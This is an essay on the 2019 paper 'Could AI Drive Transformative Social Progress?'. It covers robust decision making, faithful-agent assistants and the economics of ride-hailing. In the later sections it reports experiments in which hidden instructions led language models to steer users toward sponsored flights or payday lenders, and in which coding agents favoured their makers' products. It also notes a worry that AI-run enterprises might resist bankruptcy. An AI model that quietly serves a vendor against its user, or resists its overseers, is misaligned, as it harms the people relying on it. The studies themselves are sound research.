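# "Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?": the 2019 paper by Edward Parson, Robert Lempert and co-authors

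## Where the paper came from and what it asks

In September 2019, Edward Parson, Robert Lempert and four colleagues published *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, which asks whether artificial intelligence could make people freer and more equal, and what technological, economic and political conditions that would require. They complained that writers of dystopias often worked out the causes of a bad future in some detail, while hopeful accounts tended to stop at gains in a single area such as medicine or scientific research. They wanted to think seriously about how a good outcome might come about. They call the result speculative, and most of its claims are conjectures.

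### The authors and the Edmonton workshop

Edward Parson is a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to his UCLA profile, he studies international environmental law, how governments use science and technology in making policy, and the politics and economics of regulation. In an interview, Amii's *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute* (2019), he said he came to AI from environmental and energy policy, through an old interest in how societies can get the benefits of a technology and limit the harms. He called AI "the weirdest technology in the world" because nobody can say exactly what it is. He and his colleague Richard Re oversaw AI PULSE, a project at the law school. It opened a website for work on AI law and policy in March 2019 with money from the Open Philanthropy Project (UCLA Law, 2019).

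Robert Lempert directed a centre for long-range policy at RAND, the American research organisation, and had spent much of his career on methods for groups that must make decisions without agreeing on a forecast. The paper lists no affiliations for the other four authors, Ben Armstrong, Evan Crothers, Chad DeChant and Nick Novelli. DeChant is very likely the computer scientist who created a course on AI safety, ethics and policy as a doctoral student at Columbia University, according to his Union of Concerned Scientists profile. Armstrong is probably the University of Waterloo student who wrote *Exploring the Relationship Between Social Choice and Machine Learning*, a thesis outline on voting theory and AI.

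The six worked together at the Summer Institute on AI and Society, held in Edmonton from 21 to 24 July 2019. Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, who ran the institute, describe its format in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (2019). Eighty researchers, professionals and advanced students spent the first day on short briefings. Lempert gave one on how different algorithm designs might affect society. Anyone, however junior, could then pitch a project. Participants pitched twelve projects, narrowed them to eight by choosing which to join, and had about a day and a half to produce something. One of the eight groups, the "levelers", produced this paper.

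The organisers call all eight workshop outputs provisional and describe the manner of publishing them as "explicitly half-baked". Parson and colleagues say their own ideas came from "just two days of discussions". The paper is nonetheless labelled "Peer reviewed" in the University of California's online repository. That label should count for little, because the organisers mention only a few weeks of further polishing and no referees, and the paper was published just nine weeks after the workshop ended.

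The organisers also expected each group to publish a finished paper, and promised links. No finished version of the levelers paper appears to exist. RAND added *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (2019) to its list of outside publications in February 2020, and the Living Library, an online digest of research on governance, reprinted Parson's abstract without comment. Nobody seems to have published a reply. Lempert returned to the use of history in thinking about AI policy in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025), but those conference proceedings do not complete the 2019 paper. The gap that paper aimed to fill still draws complaints. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* objects that even ambitious essays on AI list areas of social life for "reimagining" and never examine what that would require.

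### Lempert's two scenarios

The group's name and much of its thinking almost certainly came from *Bezos World Or Levelers*, an essay Lempert wrote for AI PULSE in February 2019. The paper does not cite the essay, but it mentions "a levelers world" near the end. Lempert (2019) sketched two versions of the year 2050. In Bezos World, named after the founder of Amazon, current trends continue. Machines do the work and life is comfortable and convenient, but most people are economically irrelevant, and a few owners hold the wealth and power. Lempert thought job training and a basic income would do little to address such a change. His alternative is named after the Levellers of the English Civil War, who were among the first to argue for markets as a route to equality. In the Levelers scenario, independent people use AI to do together what now takes a large firm, creating "a world with many Uber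 drivers, but no Ubers".

The mechanism is a fall in transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms and making sure they deliver. Economists since Ronald Coase have used these costs to explain why firms exist. When arranging every task by separate contract costs more than giving instructions to employees, a company with managers will win out. Nobody could have run a railway, for example, through thousands of one-off contracts. AI can do much of the searching and matching cheaply. Lempert's example is Gigster, a firm that used AI to assemble teams of temporary workers for corporate clients. With the same tool, workers could hire capital instead of being hired by its owners. A few people who want to build a car, for instance, could find the skills they lack and rent a 3D manufacturing plant for the job.

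Coase's theory depends on the difference between the cost of coordinating through the market and the cost of coordinating inside a firm, and AI may lower both. Uber complicates the hopeful reading. By Lempert's figures, it had some 750,000 drivers in the United States and roughly 10,000 full-time employees, so software had already replaced most of the employment relationship, yet the company kept control of the work. Lempert acknowledges the problem, writing that firms are using the new capabilities for their own ends and that a strong government might have to break up monopolies in data and networks before the Levelers scenario could last. Lower coordination costs may therefore make his scenario possible without making it likely. The essay sets aside most of the political questions, some of which the Edmonton group took up.

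### The analogy with early markets

Both texts draw on a history that Parson and colleagues take from the economist Albert Hirschman's *The Passions and the Interests* (1977) and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017). In this history, an artisan in a society of aristocratic rank and chartered monopolies worked for a lord and deferred to him. Markets loosened that tie by letting artisans choose their customers and lords choose their suppliers, which put the two on a more equal footing. People who favoured markets therefore commonly favoured equality too. As late as the mid-nineteenth century, in Lempert's telling, Abraham Lincoln could picture a nation of small proprietors whose few employees were apprentices on their way to owning a business.

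Then the machinery of the industrial revolution gave large enterprises far lower unit costs than small ones, an advantage that only great concentrations of capital could exploit. People gained enormously as consumers, but on the assembly line and in the office they were again taking orders. Governments passed antitrust laws and workers formed unions, which together restored part of the balance. The authors believe that current technology and economic trends are now upsetting that balance, and they ask whether AI could deliver on the older promise.

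The analogy is good evidence against the common assumption that markets and new technology have a fixed effect on equality. The effect changed when the method of production changed, and again when people organised. The analogy also shows how wrong intelligent optimists can be, since the early supporters of commerce did not foresee the factory. Their picture of equality was also incomplete, because Lincoln's America of independent proprietors was a country with slavery.

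The history is a much weaker guide to what AI will do, and some of it counts against the authors' argument. If economies of scale broke the link between markets and equality, then a technology that needs huge datasets, scarce experts and, in the authors' words, "lots of capital" looks more like the railway than the artisan's workshop. AI may also affect the demand for workers differently. *Artificial intelligence could mean technological advancement but only for a privileged few*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, gives the example of mechanised cotton spinning, which raised a worker's output about 500-fold while lowering the skill required. Technical progress in that period increased the overall demand for labour and so raised wages, whereas AI could reduce that demand. Unions had leverage only as long as employers needed their members, so if AI removes that need, the old remedy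 may not be available again.

### Why the design of the technology matters

Parson and colleagues mostly accept that society decides what a technology does, but they think its technical details still matter. They start from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, powerful interests have grown up around it and resist control. Parson and colleagues treat this as a lasting tension but deny that it makes control impossible. They add the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law, "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". Particular technologies favour particular uses. For example, machine learning as of 2019 needed large sets of labelled examples, which drew developers towards criminal justice and health care, where such records existed. Mistakes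 in these fields did great harm, and no one had weighed those stakes much in advance.

The design feature that matters most to the argument is the objective function, the score that an automated system is designed to maximise. A navigation app, for example, scores each possible route, giving shorter expected trips higher scores, and recommends the route that scores best. Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte report that another Edmonton group studied these apps and noticed that they sent large numbers of drivers down the same residential shortcuts, because the score did not account for quiet streets. Choosing the score looks like an engineering decision, but it also determined which residents would live with the noise. Town planners already understood neighbourhood traffic, but people did not recognise that navigation apps affected it until the cars had arrived, which is a small-scale example of Collingridge's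 dilemma.

"Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?" focuses on a class of effects that Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) called the middle range in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*. Most AI then in use contributed to decisions that people and organisations already made, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a court's ruling. Middle-range AI would go further, for instance by coordinating production on a larger scale than any present company does, or by allowing deliberate control of outcomes that markets now produce without anyone choosing them. But people would still develop and deploy it, which separates the middle range from scenarios in which AI escapes human control. In the Amii interview Parson spoke of impacts "five, 10, 20 years out", and the first of those dates has already passed.

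Other researchers agreed that the middle had received too little attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, drew on the AI PULSE introduction to argue that dividing research into "near-term" and "long-term" may have led people to neglect what falls between. But their main point is also an argument against a single middle category. They separate four things that such labels combine: how advanced the systems are, how far off the effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. For example, ordinary algorithms could have effects on inequality that last for generations. The levelers paper is easier to place on these scales, since it deals with large, lasting and very uncertain effects of systems that need not be especially advanced. Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, examined whether people who worry about present-day AI and people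 who worry about the distant future both have reason to care about the medium term. He found some support for the idea, but several areas remained unclear.

### The argument in outline

Parson and colleagues reason about this middle range by backcasting, a method that John Robinson developed for energy planning in the early 1980s. They describe a future worth having and work back to what it would require, whereas a forecaster starts from the present and asks where it is heading. Their desired future keeps free speech, a free press, private property and markets, so they are not proposing to level society by abolishing any of these. Because they never predict this future, calling it improbable is a weak objection. It would be more serious to show that their conditions are out of reach, or that meeting them would not bring the future about.

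The first condition is that AI systems should use decision rules that allow for several forecasts and several sets of values, as in the robust decision making that Lempert helped to develop. Most systems instead maximise one score under one set of assumptions about the world. The second is that they should act as faithful agents, pursuing the interests of the person or group they serve and giving no weight to their maker's. The third is economic and political support, because such systems would threaten the profits of powerful companies. They would need start-up money and talent from people who do not expect to grow rich, a business model that keeps them loyal to their users, some way of surviving attacks by incumbents, and perhaps favourable laws on data, intellectual property and monopoly.

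All this is meant to serve what the abstract calls "greater human liberty, agency, and equality". The paper doesn't define agency, but Lempert does in his essay, borrowing from the economist Amartya Sen: people have agency when they can make reasoned choices about their own lives, act on them and judge the results by their own values. A person under house arrest may spend the day just as someone who chose to stay home would, but without having made that choice. The programme includes more than better collective decisions. Three of the five large reorganisations of society that the authors sketch are commercial: smaller social-media platforms in place of the giants, ride-hailing that works for drivers, and groups of individuals who sell goods and services without a corporation between them and the market. The other two concern political debate and public administration.

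## Decisions that hold up under uncertain facts and disputed values

Parson and colleagues think virtually all automated decision systems work like the navigation app, which ranks routes by a single score. Some deal with uncertainty by giving each possible future a probability and averaging the scores, but they still maximise one number. In robust decision making (RDM), the model for the paper's first condition, analysts instead look for options that do acceptably well across many possible futures and several views of what a good result is.

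### Two orders of analysis

Researchers at RAND developed RDM around 2000 for problems of deep uncertainty. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, uses that term for decisions where the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how likely various futures are or what their actions would lead to. They often disagree about values as well. Nobody can estimate the odds that a climate policy will succeed over a century the way an insurer estimates the odds of a house fire.

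Policy analysts usually follow an approach that Lempert calls "predict then act". They agree on what the future will be like, find the best decision for it, and then check how far that decision depends on their assumptions. People who dispute the forecast have to win that argument before they can discuss the decision, and rival forecasts can lead to gridlock. In the alternative, "agree on decisions", analysts start with a proposed strategy, use computer models to find the conditions in which it would fail, and try to improve it. Two people who expect different futures may still support the same sea wall. *Embedding (Some) Benefit-Cost Concepts Into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (2014) extends this approach to ethics, proposing that analysts begin with a wide range of moral views, find out which of them change the ranking of the options, and seek consensus on actions that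 hold up across the whole range.

Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022), a philosophical assessment of RDM, describes an early study that followed the method's usual steps. David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. They framed the choice as one between a tax, subsidies and a combination, and built a model of how energy users adopt new technology. They ran each policy through 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions and identified the five assumptions that mattered most to the choice. To compare the trade-offs, they mapped which policy did better as severe climate damage, or departures from textbook economics, became more probable. The combination did best when both probabilities were moderate or high. Finally, they searched the wider set of assumptions for counterexamples, which can lead analysts to revise the policies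 and repeat the process.

Two measures do most of the work in such comparisons. Write S(a, c) for the score of option a in case c, where a case is one future combined with one weighting of values. Regret is the gap between an option and the best option available in the same case:

regret(a, c) = [highest S(b, c) among all options b] − S(a, c)

The other measure is the share of the n cases in which an option reaches a threshold T:

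share(a) = [number of cases c in which S(a, c) ≥ T] ÷ n

To accept an option because it reaches the threshold, instead of seeking the highest score, is to satisfice.

### A worked example

Suppose a town must choose a plan for its main road. Traffic may stay light or become heavy, and some residents care most about speed while others care most about quiet. That gives four cases. The scores are invented.

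| Plan | Light traffic, speed first | Light traffic, quiet first | Heavy traffic, speed first | Heavy traffic, quiet first | Average | Largest regret | Cases at 55 or more | Cases at 75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: widen the road | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 72.5 | 85 | 3 | 3 |
| B: add a bus lane | 70 | 65 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| C: close it to through traffic | 40 | 95 | 30 | 95 | 65 | 60 | 2 | 2 |

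An analyst who weights the four cases equally and maximises the average score will choose A. But if traffic is heavy and residents want quiet, A scores 10 and C scores 95, so choosing A produces a regret of 85. B is not the best plan in any of the cases, but it is the only one that scores at least 55 in all of them, and its largest regret is smaller than that of A or C.

If the town raises the threshold to 75, A passes three cases and B passes none, even though the roads and the residents are the same. Whoever picks 55 or 75 is deciding how poor a result people should have to accept, so the threshold involves a value judgement, just as the weights in an average do.

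### The lake study

In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) tried to extend RDM to people who disagree about what the problem is. They imagined a town on the shore of a clean lake. Development would benefit some residents, harm others and pollute the water, and nobody knows how much pollution would tip the lake into a worse state. They took three worldviews from the cultural theory of risk (hierarchist, egalitarian and individualist) and gave each its own assumptions about the lake and its own goals.

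A policy in this model is a small formula. In the hierarchist version, the town sets a pollution target, tightens regulation as pollution exceeds the target or warning signs appear, and pays for more job training as unemployment rises. A search algorithm looked for good settings of the four numbers involved. According to a later replication, it ran for 10,000 iterations for each worldview and tested candidates in 100 random runs of 100 time steps each. Lempert and Turner then evaluated each group's preferred strategies under the other groups' assumptions. They measured regret as the distance between a strategy's results and the nearest of the best trade-offs available under those assumptions. To find a compromise, they redesigned the policy so that the town would hold regulation constant, as egalitarians preferred, until the pollution intensity of development fell below a set level.

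No real residents took part, so the study demonstrates a technique but cannot show that people would accept the result. The numbers also look fragile. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, re-created the three worldviews with the same parameters and got clearly different strategies. For egalitarians their search returned a single strategy where Lempert and Turner had found a range, and total economic performance ran from 380 to 500 instead of 350 to 530. They used different software and did not know the original random seed. Their tests suggested that 10,000 iterations were too few and that every search would settle only at about 80,000. The discrepancy may therefore come from the search rather than the lake, but a town would still struggle to agree on a compromise that changes with the software. When Schönwandt and colleagues replaced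 the worldviews with 49 "value personas", built from four values such as wealth and care for nature, even the best strategies for different personas differed widely.

### Two challenges to the rule

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing, the rule of choosing what is good enough across the widest range of cases, makes sense as a rule. They begin with the intuition in its favour, which is that a government may adopt the policy that looks best on its experts' best guess when the policy would be a disaster on other probability estimates that fit the evidence. But a policy that fails on one estimate may succeed on many others, so the objection has force only if we can say that the policy fails on *most* of them. To measure "most", analysts need to weight the estimates, and those weights look like probabilities of probabilities. With such weights, analysts can average the estimates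 into the single forecast that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

In the road example, B reaches 55 in every case, so that result doesn't depend on how the cases are weighted. At 75, A beats C by three cases to two when each case counts equally. If the fourth case counted for half the total and the other three shared the rest equally, C would win by two-thirds to a half.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply on RDM's behalf. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence calls for equally vague beliefs. If so, none of the candidate probability estimates is the single correct one, and a measure of how many of them favour a policy is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many readers this will persuade. RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that a correct one exists. The reply also fails for most RDM studies, because they count futures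 rather than probability estimates, and exactly one future will come about.

The contrast that Parson and colleagues draw in the 2019 paper between RDM and single-valued optimisation is less sharp than they suggest. A pass rate over equally weighted futures is an average in which a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and a computer can maximise it like any other objective function. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this maximising only in a shallow sense, and they are partly right, because the person who sets the threshold still isn't seeking the highest payoff.

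An analyst could measure robustness by counting the cases in which an option is *best*, as the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, instead of those in which it is good enough. Herbert Simon's classic account of satisficing does not justify the "good enough" standard in RDM, because it concerns people who search through options one at a time and stop early to save effort, whereas RDM analysts compare options they already have.

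Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory. If each probability estimate is a voter, Starr's rule amounts to plurality voting, and satisficing to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 40 per cent of voters favour a carbon tax alone and 60 per cent favour a tax with subsidies. If the second policy is split into a generous and a modest version, its supporters may divide evenly, so that the tax alone wins with 40 per cent. Under approval voting, most of those supporters would vote for both versions. This is an advantage in policy analysis, where analysts can divide one option into as many variants as they like.

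The defence works only if the threshold is a fixed score. RDM analysts typically look for small regret instead, and an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the town counts a regret of 30 or less as small. With only A and B to choose from, B passes in all four cases and A in three. Adding C raises B's regret in the fourth case from 0 to 35, so A and B are tied at three cases each. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore want RDM researchers to give up regret thresholds, above all where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. An uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it, yet every policy would then have zero regret. They also concede that a voting method without a threshold might turn out better than approval voting.

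### From robustness to pluralism and equality

Mogensen and Thorstad deliberately set aside robustness across different *values*, which is the kind that Parson and colleagues most need. Parson and colleagues call the step from RDM to more inclusive and equitable decisions "hopeful speculation". The hope has some basis. In the road example, an analyst who examines the cases separately will notice that A's one failure falls on the residents who want quiet, which someone who sees only A's average will miss.

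But disagreement about values differs from uncertainty about facts. Only one of the two traffic futures will happen, so a plan that would have failed in the other does no harm. Both groups of residents already live in the town, so a plan that passes under most value weightings may still fail the same people every time. Counting cases also favors whichever view the analyst splits into the most versions. If the analyst enters three slightly different versions of "speed first" instead of one, A's pass rate at 75 rises from three cases in four to seven in eight, even though the residents are the same. The town could require a plan to pass under every weighting, but then failing under any one listed view would rule a plan out, and views left off the list would still be ignored.

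RDM is even further from ensuring equality. A threshold only sets a minimum, so if it is 55, a plan that gives one group 56 and the other 100 passes, as does a plan that gives both 78. A method that accommodates all values must also accommodate those of people who do not much mind inequality. RDM can promote equality if its users make equality a goal or set a high minimum for those who do worst, but the method does not commit them to doing so.

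### The rule or the deliberation

RDM's developers present it mainly as an aid to deliberation rather than as a rule. In a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and three colleagues wrote that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert still describes robust solutions as something experts and participants produce together by deliberating with the help of analysis. If most of the benefit comes from deliberation, an AI system that applies the threshold formula by itself may provide little of that benefit.

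The evidence is thin, but it suggests that agreement depends more on the people involved than on the analytical tools. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, describes a three-year process on landslide risk in a small Italian town. Researchers sorted the views from 43 interviews into three narratives: that industry had overbuilt the mountain, that heavier rain called for concrete barriers, and that money was short and a few homes might have to move. Participants chose a narrative, rewrote it to suit them and worked out a preferred plan with technical experts. The groups then negotiated a compromise without Lempert and Turner's tools, though Linnerooth-Bayer thinks these could have been quite helpful at that stage. She also asks whether such sophisticated tools might exclude ordinary people.

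One town without a comparison group cannot settle the matter, and RDM has no long track record to weigh against it. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing evaluations cover how people use and perceive the tools, because the long-run results of the decisions are not yet known. The stress test is the part most likely to still work when automated, because software can run an option through thousands of cases and report where it fails. But the lake compromise depended on someone thinking of a new kind of policy, and the Italian compromise depended on residents rewriting the description of their own problem.

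### An assistant unsure of its user's interests

A personal assistant faces the same difficulty with a single user. Even if it is loyal to her rather than to its vendor, it has to act on an estimate of what she wants. Parson and colleagues want it to serve her long-term interests over her passing impulses. They admit that these interests are hard to define, that behaviour is an imperfect guide to them, and that the estimate will need constant correction.

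Suppose a user watches videos until one in the morning but has told her AI assistant that she wants to run before work. The videos may be a habit she would like to break, or they may be her only hour to herself, and running just something she feels she ought to want. More viewing data will not show which reading is right, because both predict the same late nights. A system that maximised one expected score would weight the two readings by their estimated probabilities and act on the average. A system designed with RDM would compare its options under each reading separately. Locking the app at eleven works well on the first reading and badly on the second, while a reminder that she can dismiss is tolerable on both. If no option were tolerable on both, the assistant should ask her, which is one practical application of the paper's requirement that AI know when and how to seek guidance.

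Parson and colleagues describe a "core design tension" in how hard it should be for her to override the assistant's advice. If she can dismiss the advice instantly, the assistant won't restrain the impulses it is meant to check, but if overriding takes real effort, she will have trouble escaping its mistakes. How much effort it should take depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A ten-second wait before a late-night purchase does little harm if the assistant has misjudged her, but the same wait before a call for help could do a great deal.

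The authors compare the assistant to a wise parent, which invites the charge of paternalism. They answer that the user, unlike a child, keeps ultimate authority. This answer is incomplete, because people can find that authority too tiresome to use. A user steered into good habits by friction she didn't notice also lacks agency in Lempert's sense, because she never made a reasoned choice. The designers' reasoning can also become circular. If they treat every override as an impulse, nothing the user does can count as evidence against the assistant. If its nudges cut her viewing, the drop will look like proof that she wanted to watch less.

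One safeguard, based on RDM, is to always keep "she means what she does" among the readings that any recommendation must satisfy. Another is to let the user set the burden herself in advance, much as people hand a friend their car keys before a party, and remove it when she likes.

### AI research on uncertain and conflicting objectives

In 2019 Parson and colleagues wrote that RDM had not been used in AI or machine learning, although RDM analysts use classification algorithms from machine learning to find the conditions in which a plan fails. AI researchers did have similar tools, such as the robust Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the planner knows only a range for the probability of each outcome. The standard aim is to find the policy with the best worst case. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that this aim is too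 conservative when nothing is actively working against the agent. Several policies may also have the same worst case but differ elsewhere, so the paper breaks ties by discarding any policy if another does at least as well across the whole range of probabilities and better somewhere in it.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) deals with agents that must learn directly from the real world, starting without an accurate model. It defines regret differently, against the best result an agent could guarantee under the worst conditions its model allows, rather than the best option for the conditions that actually arise. Both papers concern agents that may be wrong about the facts, but neither addresses disputed values. In both, the agent still pursues some kind of optimum.

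Work on uncertain values has a separate history. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that designers should not treat an AI system's objective as fully specified. This idea led to "assistance games", in which the system is not given the person's goals and has to infer them while helping. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) builds on that approach but argues that researchers have concentrated on how systems might learn good behaviour and have paid little attention to evaluating deployed systems under varying conditions and specifications of human values. Such an evaluation would be close to an RDM stress test with an AI system in place of a policy.

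The problem is harder when the user's own values do not rank the options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built as optimisers cannot recognise such cases. A traveller may be torn between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. If the two were equally good, taking ten euros off the Lisbon trip would make Lisbon the better choice. Often the discount does not settle the choice, and then the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. An agent that adds up weighted scores will always report a winner or a tie. An agent that lists every option that cannot be improved on one goal without loss on another will list both cities, but it would also list both preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake, which is not a hard choice for anyone. Wang acknowledges that large language models complicate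 the argument, because they can readily produce text describing a choice as hard.

Satisficing does not remove this blind spot, because it treats two options that pass the threshold the same way whether the user is indifferent between them or torn. This does little harm in an RDM study, where people make the final choice. Wang argues that human oversight is not enough in many settings, and explores using an ensemble instead. Even an agent that recognised a hard choice could not resolve it as people do, by deliberating until they come to prefer one option, unless its designers let it modify its own objectives. A personal assistant that could do so would be deciding what its user cares about, which Parson and colleagues wanted to leave to the user.

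## AI that serves its users, and how it could be paid for

An assistant could handle uncertainty well and still work for somebody other than its user. Parson and colleagues meant their second condition, the faithful agent, to prevent this. The demanding part is that it applies even when the system is unsure what its user wants. If an assistant cannot tell whether its user would prefer the cheap hotel or the comfortable one, its maker's commission must not influence the choice.

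Such an agent could haggle over purchases, rent out its user's car while she is at work, help with her investments or advise her on her rights in a dispute with the authorities. Its loyalty would have limits. The authors want an assistant that can distinguish a user looking for a quiet picnic spot from one looking for a place to commit a murder, and they admit that people will lie about their plans or try to disable the safeguards. Writing the limits into software would also force societies to spell out rules they have been more comfortable leaving vague.

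The authors doubt that the market will supply this loyalty. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Uber all hold a dominant position over the people who use their systems. An Uber driver sees the trips that the app offers her, but not the trips it offers others or the score it maximises, so she can hardly tell whether Uber treats her badly. Even if she could, she would have few alternatives. The company gains by steering her behaviour and collecting her data, and governments have their own reasons to want back doors. The authors cite no studies to support their claim that these systems put the company first, and appeal partly to "common sense". By 2026 researchers had begun to test assistants directly.

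### Whose interests assistants serve

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 language models as travel agents. Hidden instructions encouraged but did not require each model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored one and another at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64 per cent of users whose details suggested wealth and to 49 per cent of those who seemed poorer.

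In View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blogger objected that the models were only following instructions, and that a richer traveller may sensibly pay more for a better airline. Brand quality is a poor explanation, since Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial. The blogger is right about the instructions, and the experiment is not evidence that any company's public assistant steers its users in this way. It is still a problem for the idea of a faithful agent, because a mild suggestion in a text the user would never see was enough to make most of these models put her interests second.

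Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials, but in only 1 per cent when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. This is encouraging, though it protects only people who already suspect the advice. The worst results came when a user in financial distress talked to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted these cases by searching for lenders' names and loan terms, a method they found overstated the count by less than 2 per cent.

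An AI product can favour its maker's services even when nobody pays for placement. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments on coding agents, which write software for their users. When a task required a program to use an AI model, Claude Code chose one from its maker, Anthropic, more than 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose one from OpenAI. When told that the competitor's product was faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, while Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88 per cent of runs. The researchers then ran the same Claude model outside Claude Code, whose built-in material included a guide to Anthropic's tools, and the figure dropped to 16 per cent. They did not report the same comparison for Codex. The favouritism was not general, since neither agent gave higher marks to code that carried its own maker's name.

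Newer models have since replaced most of those in these studies, and the rates will have changed. But a model's loyalty will probably still depend heavily on the instructions and tools that a company puts around it. That supports the authors' suspicion of vendors. It also gives some hope to anyone who wants to build a more loyal system by putting different instructions and tools around an existing model.

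### Sharing the gains from a ride

Ride-hailing is the paper's clearest example of what faithful agents might change. An AI system would act for a driver or a group of drivers and deal with several companies, including new ones, instead of one platform setting terms for everybody. Riders might have their own assistants. The agents would look for terms that create the most total value and then divide it fairly. Investors and managers would still be paid, but at competitive rates.

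Suppose a rider would pay up to $30 for a trip, a driver would do it for $14, and matching them costs $2, including a normal return on the capital involved. The trip creates a surplus of 30 − 14 − 2 = $14. These invented figures show two ways to divide it:

| | Platform sets the terms | Agents split the surplus equally |
|---|---|---|
| Rider pays | $26 | $23 |
| Driver receives | $15 | $21 |
| Cost of the service | $2 | $2 |
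| Platform's rent | $9 | $0 |
| Rider's gain | $4 | $7 |
| Driver's gain | $1 | $7 |

The $9 is rent, meaning income above what is needed to pay for all the inputs. Taking it away from the platform does not make this trip more valuable, but it can make other trips possible. A second rider who would pay at most $20 stays at home if the fare is $26, even though her trip would create a surplus of $4.

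The authors don't define "equitably", and the equal split is only one reading of it. A driver who badly needs the money has a weak bargaining position, so even an agent that gets her the best available deal may get her only $15. The proposal also contains a conflict, because dividing the surplus equally requires someone to know that the rider would pay $30, but the rider's loyal assistant does better for her by claiming that she would pay only $20. Fair division therefore needs binding rules for the agents in addition to their loyalty to each client.

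The platform also has to agree to deal with the drivers' agent, or the drivers need somewhere else to find riders. Software that monitors several apps at once would weaken the largest network's advantage, so a dominant company might block it. Drivers who set prices together could also face antitrust action, because the law may treat an agreement among independent contractors as price-fixing. Stronger enforcement, which the authors favour as a possible remedy, could then harm drivers rather than dominant companies unless lawmakers made an exception.

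### Enterprises run by AI

Parson and colleagues also imagine AI systems, possibly owning themselves, that run factories, apartment buildings or transit lines for a social purpose, though they mostly raise questions about the idea. An enterprise with a fixed mission cannot adapt when conditions change, but one that can rewrite its mission might abandon its original purpose, for example by moving a transit system into the adult film business. Charity law has long dealt with a milder version of this problem. The enterprise would also have to behave legally and ethically while competing with firms that follow looser rules.

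An enterprise that took no rent could charge less than its rivals and gradually weaken their market power, unless they accepted years of losses to keep their position. If it earned rents anyway, the authors would not let it keep them, and the money might go to the public treasury or to a fund for similar ventures. Giving away its surplus would leave the enterprise with little reserve for a bad year, which makes the authors' last worry, bankruptcy, more pressing. They expect some of these enterprises to go bankrupt, ask how to ensure that the software does not resist when that happens, and suggest that a new kind of bankruptcy court may be necessary.

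### Getting started

The cheapest way to begin would be to adapt systems that commercial developers have already built. The authors were unsure in 2019 whether this was legally or technically possible, and they worried that adapted systems might "sneakily import the interests of their developers". The alternative would be to build systems from scratch and pay for the data, computing power and skilled staff.

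Open-weight models have made the first route much more practical. The ten that Maier and colleagues tested came from six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. A co-operative could download one and adapt it with its own instructions, which would save the cost of building a first system. It would still have to check the model itself for favouritism. Rates in the flight test ranged from 17 per cent for one open model to 81 per cent for another, so the choice of model matters. The co-operative would also depend on large companies for the next model, which they might decide not to release.

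The right data would be hard to get. Companies have plenty of records of what people click on, watch and buy, which is what a vendor needs, but much less data exists on whether the purchases were good for them. Labeling the data also posed a problem for a project about equality, because in 2019 developers relied on large numbers of poorly paid workers to do it.

The authors suggest funding such AI through philanthropy, contributions from the public and other sources that do not expect large profits, though they concede that these are usually much smaller than commercial investment. They hope open-source development would attract talented engineers, including employees who had protested against their own companies and could now act on their convictions by contributing money and skills. Donors may have partisan aims, but the authors think this matters less when many agents with different purposes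 overlap. Libertarian foundations might pay for personal assistants that increase individual freedom.

Volunteers can build important things, and Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, point to Wikipedia as a success of the co-operative tradition. They also report that Microsoft put $1 billion in a single year into developing the language model GPT-3 through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. Leading AI models have needed far more computing power than an encyclopedia does, and far fewer contributors.

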